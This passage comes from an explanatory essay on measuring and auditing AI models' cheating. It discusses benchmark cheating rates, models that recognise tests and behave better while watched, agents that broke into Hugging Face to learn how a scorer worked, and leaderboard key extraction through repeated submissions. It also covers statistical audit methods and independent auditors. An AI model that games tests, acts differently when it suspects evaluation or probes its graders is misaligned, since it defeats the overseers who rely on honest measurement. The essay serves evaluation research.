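The middle column suggests that the sharp drop in measured cheating between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 is probably due more to declared rules than to the new version. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a Gray Swan benchmark, presumably the one behind the tracker, in which cheating means crossing a *declared* line, such as leaving the authorised scope of a security test. CheatBench mostly leaves the line implicit. When its prompt included a plain warning, GPT-6 Astra's score fell almost to the level Gray Swan found for its successor, while Gemini's stayed high in both tests. OpenAI's own evaluations also suggest that the new version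 changed little, since its system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The comparison is still indirect, because nobody seems to have run both versions on the same tasks.

The measured rate of cheating also depends on the mix of tasks. For Beam, the model in Gray Swan's report, it ranged from zero in five runs, when a security exercise could be solved within the rules, to four in five when it could not. Beam cheated in 17 of the 79 runs the report lists, or 22%. Weighting the eight scenarios equally, as CheatBench does with its categories, would give 29%. GPT-6 Astra would have scored zero on CheatBench's software tasks alone and 90% on its mathematics tasks alone.

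Evaluators also disagree about what to count. Suppose a model tries to cheat in 20 of 100 runs, succeeds in 8 of them, and completes another 30 tasks honestly. Its cheating rate is 20% if all attempts count, 8% if only successful cheats count, and 21% if successful cheats are taken as a share of its 38 successes. ImpossibleBench counts successful cheats, while CheatBench counts failed attempts in several categories. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of hacking tasks, also counts failed attempts, and contrasts this approach with an earlier audit that found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%.

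The UK's AI Security Institute uses another definition of cheating, which National Law Review's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They “Cheat”* quotes as reaching a goal by an unintended route that is out of scope or explicitly disallowed. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates of 7.8% to 14.1% for five models, with 475 runs each. These were ordinary cybersecurity evaluations with an intended solution, so an agent could often succeed without cheating. But the institute had to find the cheats by monitoring and manual review, and could have missed some. Asking the models could not replace that work, because they admitted the behaviour and called it wrong less than half the time.

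Even the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can change the result. Across the nine CheatBench categories that use one, Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6% in Meta's own harness and 96.6% in a general-purpose one. A cheating rate therefore applies to a model only in a particular set-up. The ranking of models may be more stable than the rates, since Opus 5.5 is well below Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in both tests, though the order of the last two differs.

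### How to count a cheated run

Cheating also distorts the scores of tests that measure ability. METR's *50% time horizon* is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, METR published three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

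For example, suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds without cheating in 40, passes by cheating in 20 and fails without cheating in 40. Suppose also that the odds of success halve whenever the task's length doubles.

| Cheated runs count as | Success rate at 16 hours | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 40 of 100 | 10.7 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 40 of 80 | 16 hours |
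| Successes | 60 of 100 | 24 hours |

If the odds of success fell more slowly, to about 70% of their previous value with each doubling of task length, the same runs would give horizons of 7, 16 and 36 hours. When success depends only weakly on task length, a modest change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot.

Counting a cheated run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which underestimates a model that could have but found a shortcut first. Counting it as a success assumes that a model able to get past the check could also have done the work. Evaluators who don't look for cheating count these runs as successes without knowing it.

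Discarding runs in which the model cheated is neutral only if the model would have done as well on those attempts as on others of the same length. If models cheat mainly when they are stuck, discarding those runs removes likely failures and makes the model look better. The evidence that models cheat mainly when stuck is mixed. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of tasks that had originally been easy, perhaps because a shortcut is also easier to find in a simple program.

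METR did not call any of its three results robust. They differ by up to a factor of 24, depending on a choice that can't be settled from the runs, because the runs don't show what the model would have done without cheating. Two of the results are also well above 16 hours, and METR had already described measurements beyond that point as unreliable with its current tasks.

Counting cheats as failures makes sense for someone who wants finished work, because a cheated task still has to be done. It works poorly for judging whether a model is dangerous, because it counts abilities the model didn't use as ones it lacks. Closing the loophole and rerunning the tasks would be better for both purposes, but long tasks are expensive to repeat and a capable model may find another loophole.

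### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may follow rules that it would break elsewhere. Recognising the test could also help it deliberately underperform when the test measures dangerous abilities.

Suppose a model cheats in a share a of the tests it recognises and a share b of those it doesn't, and recognises a share s of all tests. The evaluator then measures

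s × a + (1 − s) × b.

Suppose a model cheats on 1% of the tests it recognises as tests (a) and 20% of those it doesn't (b), and it recognises half of them (s). Its measured cheating rate is 10.5%. If a new version recognises 95% of tests but otherwise behaves identically, the measured rate falls to just under 2%. The new version still cheats 20% of the time in real use, where it doesn't suspect a test.

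In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI describes training o3 to reason about rules against deception before acting. The rate of covert actions, in which the model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, dropped from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI cautions that the model's better recognition of tests may have confounded this result. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, so recognizing tests could also partly explain GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% on Gray Swan's tracker.

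In CheatBench, agents cheated in 74.6% of runs in which they voiced a suspicion that someone was testing their honesty, and in 62.3% of the others, so recognising a test doesn't reliably produce good behaviour. The higher rate doesn't establish that suspicion encourages cheating, because an agent usually has to find the lure before it can either suspect a trap or cheat. Agents that search more thoroughly will therefore do more of both, even if suspicion itself makes them more careful. The figures also miss any agent that recognised the test without mentioning it.

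A better experiment would give the same agent two versions of a task, one with the usual signs of an evaluation and one that looks like ordinary work. Impossible tasks are poorly suited to this because a contradiction between the instructions and the tests is a clue that the task is an evaluation. Planted answers can look more natural, but a file with exactly the right contents may also look suspicious, and more so once descriptions of such benchmarks enter the training data.

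Besides recognising a test, an agent may try to find out how it is scored. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI, quoted in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), said that its internal grader differed from the published one and that the agents gained "no improvement on evaluation score". A benchmark that recorded only higher scores or stolen answers would have missed this behaviour.

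## Auditing a measure while it is in use

Tasks with planted answers show how a model behaves when someone has set a trap. A developer also needs to know how often the everyday measure is wrong about the system's ordinary work. Moya and colleagues proved that a developer can't learn this error rate from the measure's results alone, so someone has to audit a sample of outputs by a more trusted method. A developer who can run only a few hundred audits needs to know what they establish and how long the results stay valid.

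### Correcting many cheap labels with a few trusted ones

Suppose a developer runs tests on 10,000 patches and 80% pass. Maintainers then audit another 400 patches, drawn at random from the same work, and the developer runs the tests on those too. The 80% pass rate is a precise but probably biased estimate of patch quality. The maintainers' average avoids that bias but is less precise because it covers only 400 patches.

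Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. Let f be 1 if a patch passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be 1 if the maintainers find it good and 0 if they don't. The estimate is

(average of f over the 10,000) + (average of Y − f over the 400).

If the tests pass a bad patch in 12 of the 400 audits (3%) and fail a good one in 4 (1%), the second term is −2 points and the estimate is 78%. Its 95% confidence interval is

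estimate ± 1.96 × √( Var(Y − f)/400 + Var(f)/10,000 ).

Here Var(Y − f) = 0.04 − 0.02² = 0.0396 and Var(f) = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the combined estimate has a margin of 2.1 points. The 400 audits alone would give a margin of 4.1 points, and the developer would need about 1,490 audits to match the combined estimate's margin.

The benefit shrinks quickly as the tests get worse. In the table, the errors are shares of all patches, and 80% of patches pass in every row.

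| Bad patches passed | Good patches failed | Corrected estimate | Margin | Audits needed for the same margin without the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 78% | 2.1 points | 1,490 |
| 20% | 2% | 62% | 4.3 points | 490 |
| 20% | 10% | 70% | 5.3 points | 280 |

In the last row, the developer would do better to ignore the tests, because combining them with 400 audits gives an estimate only as precise as 280 audits alone would give. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by multiplying f by a weight λ wherever it appears in the estimate. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the tests. The developer estimates the best value from the audits. In the last row it is about 0.24, which makes the estimate as precise as one from about 420 audits alone.

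*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning. The number of trusted labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between cheap and trusted labels. For the three rows of the table, the reductions are 78%, 29% and 5%.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested the correction on six machine translation datasets in which people had already scored every output. It compared pairs of translation systems and checked how often a 95% interval contained the true difference in human scores. Intervals based only on one automatic judge's scores contained it about 30% of the time. Correcting them with 20 to 200 human-scored passages raised this to close to 95%. Even a judge that tends to prefer the worse translation can reduce the number of human labels needed, because λ can be negative. But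 in simulations with very few labels, the standard statistical test was sometimes overconfident.

The correction works only if the audited patches resemble the rest, so they should be chosen at random. The measure also must not have been fitted to the audited patches, or it will look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere. Any mistakes the maintainers make directly affect the estimate.

A correction measured on one model may be wrong for another, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about model judges. Suppose 86% of a new model's patches pass, and the developer reuses the old model's correction of −2 points. The new model then appears to write good patches 84% of the time, six points better than the old one. But if 12% of its patches are bad ones that pass and 1% are good ones that fail, only 75% are good, which is three points worse than the old model.

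### Labels with a guaranteed error rate

A corrected average doesn't say which of the 10,000 labels are wrong. Someone who wants to train on those labels needs most of the individual labels to be right. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, offer a guarantee of the form

(share of wrong labels in the set) ≤ ε, with probability at least 1 − α,

where the user chooses ε and α. With both at 5%, at most one label in twenty is wrong, and the procedure fails to achieve this no more than 5% of the time.

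The method needs a cheap label for each item and a score for how uncertain that label is. It then proceeds in these steps:

1. Experts label a small random sample.
2. For each possible cut-off, the sample gives an upper limit on how many errors would remain if the developer kept every cheap label below that level of uncertainty.
3. The developer picks the highest cut-off at which the limit stays within ε.
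4. Experts label everything above the cut-off.

Suppose the target is an error rate of at most 5%, or 500 errors in 10,000 labels. The sample shows that keeping the 6,000 most certain cheap labels would leave at most 490 errors, while keeping any more could leave over 500. Experts then label the other 4,000 items. The whole set meets the target, although up to about 8% of the cheap labels in it may be wrong.

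Testing many cut-offs does not add to the risk of a false result, because raising the cut-off can only add errors. The procedure therefore fails only if the upper limit is too low at the point where the true error first exceeds ε, and the probability of that is at most α.

The guarantee holds even if the uncertainty scores are useless, but the method then saves no expert labels. In the experiments, with ε at 5%, it saved 14% of expert labels on the political bias of news articles, 18% on misinformation, 28% on headlines about global warming and 60% on a standard set of photographs. The text labels came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a newer one might save more. Accepting GPT-4o's label whenever its stated confidence was at least 90% was less safe, leaving errors in 10.1% of the global-warming labels and 7.1% of the misinformation labels.

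The guarantee covers only the average error, so the errors that remain could include the most harmful ones. It also applies only to the set the experts sampled from. Candès and colleagues treat that set as fixed, and the only randomness in their proof is the choice of which items to check, so later outputs need a new sample.

### How many audits are enough

If a share p of outputs are wrong and the auditors always recognise them, n random audits find at least one with probability

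1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 2% of the work is wrong, the chance that 100 audits find at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The developer therefore has a 13% chance of seeing a clean result.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate after a clean result. If 300 audits find no errors, the largest error rate p that would produce this result at least 5% of the time solves (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives 0.99%. This 95% limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of audits. If the 300 audits find one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

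Ruling out rare errors is expensive. Bounding the error rate near 1% takes about 300 audits that find no errors, 0.1% takes about 3,000, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. At the $50 per review that Si and colleagues paid their experts, these audits would cost $15,000, $150,000 and $1.5 million.

Auditors also miss errors. If they catch only half, 300 clean audits put the upper bound on the error rate near 2% instead of 1%. If they never catch a certain kind of error, no number of clean audits can show that it is rare.

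The prediction-powered formula gives too narrow an interval when the audits find no errors. If none of the 400 audits disagrees with the tests, the estimated Var(Y − f) is zero, so the interval includes no uncertainty about the correction, even though the tests could still be wrong in up to 0.75% of cases. When errors are rare, a developer should use the bound for clean audits or another method that doesn't rely on a normal approximation.

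### Why the result expires

These bounds describe one model's outputs on one mix of tasks. Further training changes those outputs, so the old sample no longer represents them. In the planted-bias experiments by Wang and colleagues, for example, a clean audit at step 300 would have offered no assurance about step 500.

A developer who knows how much the model has changed can extend the old bound a little. Under the √(K/2) limit given earlier, a KL divergence of 0.02 between the old and new models raises a bound of 1% to 11%. To keep the bound from exceeding 2%, the divergence could be at most 0.0002, which allows hardly any training.

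Fresh audits are usually better. Auditing 300 outputs at each of 20 checkpoints would cost $300,000 at $50 per output, so developers may prefer to audit a few outputs continuously. At 20 random audits a day, an error that occurs in 2% of outputs takes two and a half days to find on average. An error that occurs in 0.1% of outputs takes 50 days, and the training run may be over by then.

A change in users' requests can also invalidate an audit's result, even without any training. The tests may be reliable for small bug fixes but poor for new features, and an audit of a month of bug fixes would not reveal that weakness.

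### Random and targeted audits

Auditing a random sample wastes most of the auditors' time on good work. If 200 of 10,000 patches are wrong, 100 random audits would find about two. Suppose a detector flags 500 patches, including 150 of the 200 wrong ones. Auditing 100 flagged patches would find about 30. Targeted audits are therefore better for collecting examples of gaming, whether to fix the tests or to correct the model. They also make sense where one error could do great damage, such as in code that handles payments.

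Audits of flagged patches alone give a misleading error rate, 30% in this example when the true rate is 2%. Nor can they reveal errors that the detector overlooks. A developer can solve both problems by dividing the audits between flagged and unflagged patches and weighting each group by its size. With 25 audits of flagged patches and 75 of the others, the estimate is

0.05 × (error rate among the 25) + 0.95 × (error rate among the 75).

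This has a standard deviation of 0.9 points, compared with 1.4 for 100 random audits, so it is as precise as about 230 random audits. It also finds about eight wrong patches, compared with about two for 100 random audits.

Dividing patches into flagged and unflagged groups helps only while the detector's flags are informative. If the model learns to write wrong patches that look ordinary, most errors will move to the unflagged group. The developer should therefore always select some audits at random from all patches, because these might reveal kinds of gaming that nobody thought to look for.

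### What a hidden test gives away

Auditors can save money by reusing a set of trusted answers, such as a secret test key, but each score they release reveals something about the key. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the organisers report every score exactly. A participant submits some answers, changes one, and submits again. The score goes up if the new answer is right and down if it is wrong. After repeating this for every question, which takes 1,001 submissions in total, the participant can score 100% without having learned anything about the subject.

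People can exploit a test in this way without meaning to. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst who tries to predict a label from 10,000 measurements. The labels were coin flips, so no method could predict them better than chance. The analyst had 10,000 examples for training and another 10,000 as a *holdout*, a set kept aside for checking. She looked for measurements that seemed related to the label, kept only those that showed the same relationship in the holdout, and combined the 500 strongest. Her predictor scored over 63% on the holdout and 50% on new data.

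The remedy from Dwork and colleagues is a *reusable holdout*, an algorithm that gives the analyst only indirect access to the holdout. It compares a predictor's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns only the training score, so the analyst learns little about the holdout. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of safe queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that the analyst doesn't overfit too often. The method sacrifices some accuracy, and in their experiment a reported score could be off by 4 points.

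*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for competitions such as Kaggle's. The organisers publish a new score, rounded, only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise they repeat the previous best. With a margin of one point, changing a single answer out of 1,000 never produces a visible change. The score can improve by a full point at most about 100 times, so even millions of submissions reveal only limited information.

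Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test questions. Kaggle's method at the time rounded scores and limited how often people could submit, and its error could grow in proportion to √k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 would multiply that worst-case error by 10, but the Ladder's bound by only about 1.26. But in the real competition they examined, participants had hardly overfitted at all, and the two methods produced nearly the same ranking.

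The Ladder reveals more about the test set when one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so the test must be ten times as large if a participant has ten accounts. A developer who submits ten versions of a model under different names would have the same advantage.

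### Progress on a sealed audit

The pressure to game a hidden test is greatest when its score serves as a reward. In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (June 2026), Mittal and Gupta ask when such a reward can still be trusted. They consider an agent rewarded for improving its predictions. After each training step, the reward is the drop in the agent's *loss*, a measure of prediction error, on a fixed audit that the agent can't see or influence.

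If the loss goes from 2.0 to 1.5, then up to 1.8 and down to 1.2, the rewards are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.6. They add up to 0.8, which is the improvement from start to finish. The intermediate losses always cancel, so the agent can't earn more reward than its overall improvement, however long training lasts. If the developer replaced the negative reward with zero, the total would be 1.1, and an agent could earn unlimited reward by repeatedly forgetting and relearning the same material.

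A real audit has a finite number of questions, so its loss differs somewhat from the loss on all possible questions. If that difference is at most Δ for every model the agent could become, the total reward exceeds true improvement by at most 2Δ. This bound holds for any number of training steps, because the intermediate losses cancel in the sum, leaving only the first and last.

The difficulty lies in Δ. For losses between 0 and 1, N possible models and n audit questions, Mittal and Gupta give the standard bound

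Δ ≤ √( log(2N/δ) / (2n) ),

which holds with probability 1 − δ. With 1,000 possible models, 10,000 questions and δ at 5%, 2Δ is about 0.046. But a model with a million parameters, each with just two possible values, has 2^1,000,000 possible states. The formula then gives a Δ of about 5.9, which is useless for losses that can't exceed 1. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the bound becomes vacuous for models that can memorise the audit.

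In their experiments on puzzles with coloured grids, an attacker made 8,000 queries against a 200-question audit and saw only the scores. When the organisers released exact scores, apparent progress exceeded true progress by 3.24, about twice the allowed 1.64, in all 20 runs. With the Ladder, rounded scores, or a single release at the end, the excess was zero. Scoring each query on a fresh subsample reduced the excess to 1.37, which is within the limit but still a large overstatement. Using a larger audit also helped, as the attack succeeded in every run with 800 questions or fewer and in none with 3,200 or more.

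The result is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. It assumes that nobody can tamper with the audit and that the audit measures what people care about. A developer would have to ensure both by other means. The attack was also simplified, and a full-scale version stayed within the limit.

### Keeping a measure out of training

Evaluators often keep one measure out of training because training on a measure teaches the model to exploit that measure's errors. A developer who has two good measures and trains on both has none left to detect the exploitation.

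A check that the developer never uses as a reward is a good filter for models that game the tests when gaming is fairly uncommon, but it can't fix a training method that nearly always produces gaming. Suppose the check catches 90% of gaming models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, and the developer discards each run that fails and starts again. If 95% of runs produce gaming, about two thirds of the models that eventually pass will still be gaming, compared with under 10% if only half of runs produce it. Using the check as a reward would be worse, because training would then reinforce the 10% of gaming that the check misses.

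A detector that reads a model's reasoning or internal activity can likewise become less reliable if training rewards the model for passing it. As of September 2026, OpenAI's practice is not to show automated graders the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

A measure can be under optimisation pressure even when it is kept out of the reward. If a developer compares 20 equally good checkpoints and releases the one with the highest score, that score will be too high by about 1.9 standard errors on average. Kaggle handled this by splitting its test answers into two parts, one for the public scores during a competition and one used only for the final ranking.

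Developers can divide their audits in the same way. The experiment with the digit-replacement task showed that audits can correct a model during training. But the model learns from those audits, so they can't also give an unbiased estimate of its final error rate. With 400 audits, a developer might use 300 for corrections and save 100 for the finished model. An estimate from 100 audits would be less precise than one from 400, but training would not have influenced it.

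### Who should hold the trusted measure

A company that audits its own model has reasons to want a good result. It can stop checking once the numbers look right, choose a favourable test, or let the test answers leak into the training data. All of this is harder when an outsider runs the test, because the outsider can draw the random sample, keep the answers secret and return only a verdict.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out how such auditors might work at the companies with the most capable systems. It uses "auditing" more broadly, to mean an outside review of a company's safety and security claims, systems and practices. The review would cover models the company uses only internally and how the company makes decisions about safety. The report argues that auditors need access to confidential information and should define their own metrics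 instead of just confirming the company's.

They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they describe as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. They say the top two levels aren't feasible yet, and they recommend the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Until auditors reach the higher levels, an outsider may have no way to confirm that the model under test is the one customers use.

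Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds. They propose another review after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Repeated reviews take more resources. Outside auditors need secure facilities, time with the company's staff and expertise that few people have, and they need much of this again for every major change. The company also takes on some risk by letting outsiders see its secrets.

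If the company pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, because it may lose the next contract if its verdict is harsh. The company can also hire several auditors and publish only the best verdict. Suppose an honest auditor would fail a faulty system 80% of the time. If the company hires five honest auditors and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes the system is 67%. The company is selecting the highest score, as in best-of-n sampling.

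To limit these conflicts, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want an independent body to inspect auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States. Some of the authors have ties of the kind they want auditors to disclose, since they work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain from more demand for audits. This doesn't make their proposals wrong.

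Making auditors independent does not make them more accurate. Developers and auditors could measure that accuracy by mixing outputs with known faults into the sample, as *DeepFact* did with its hidden claims, and reporting how many the auditors caught.
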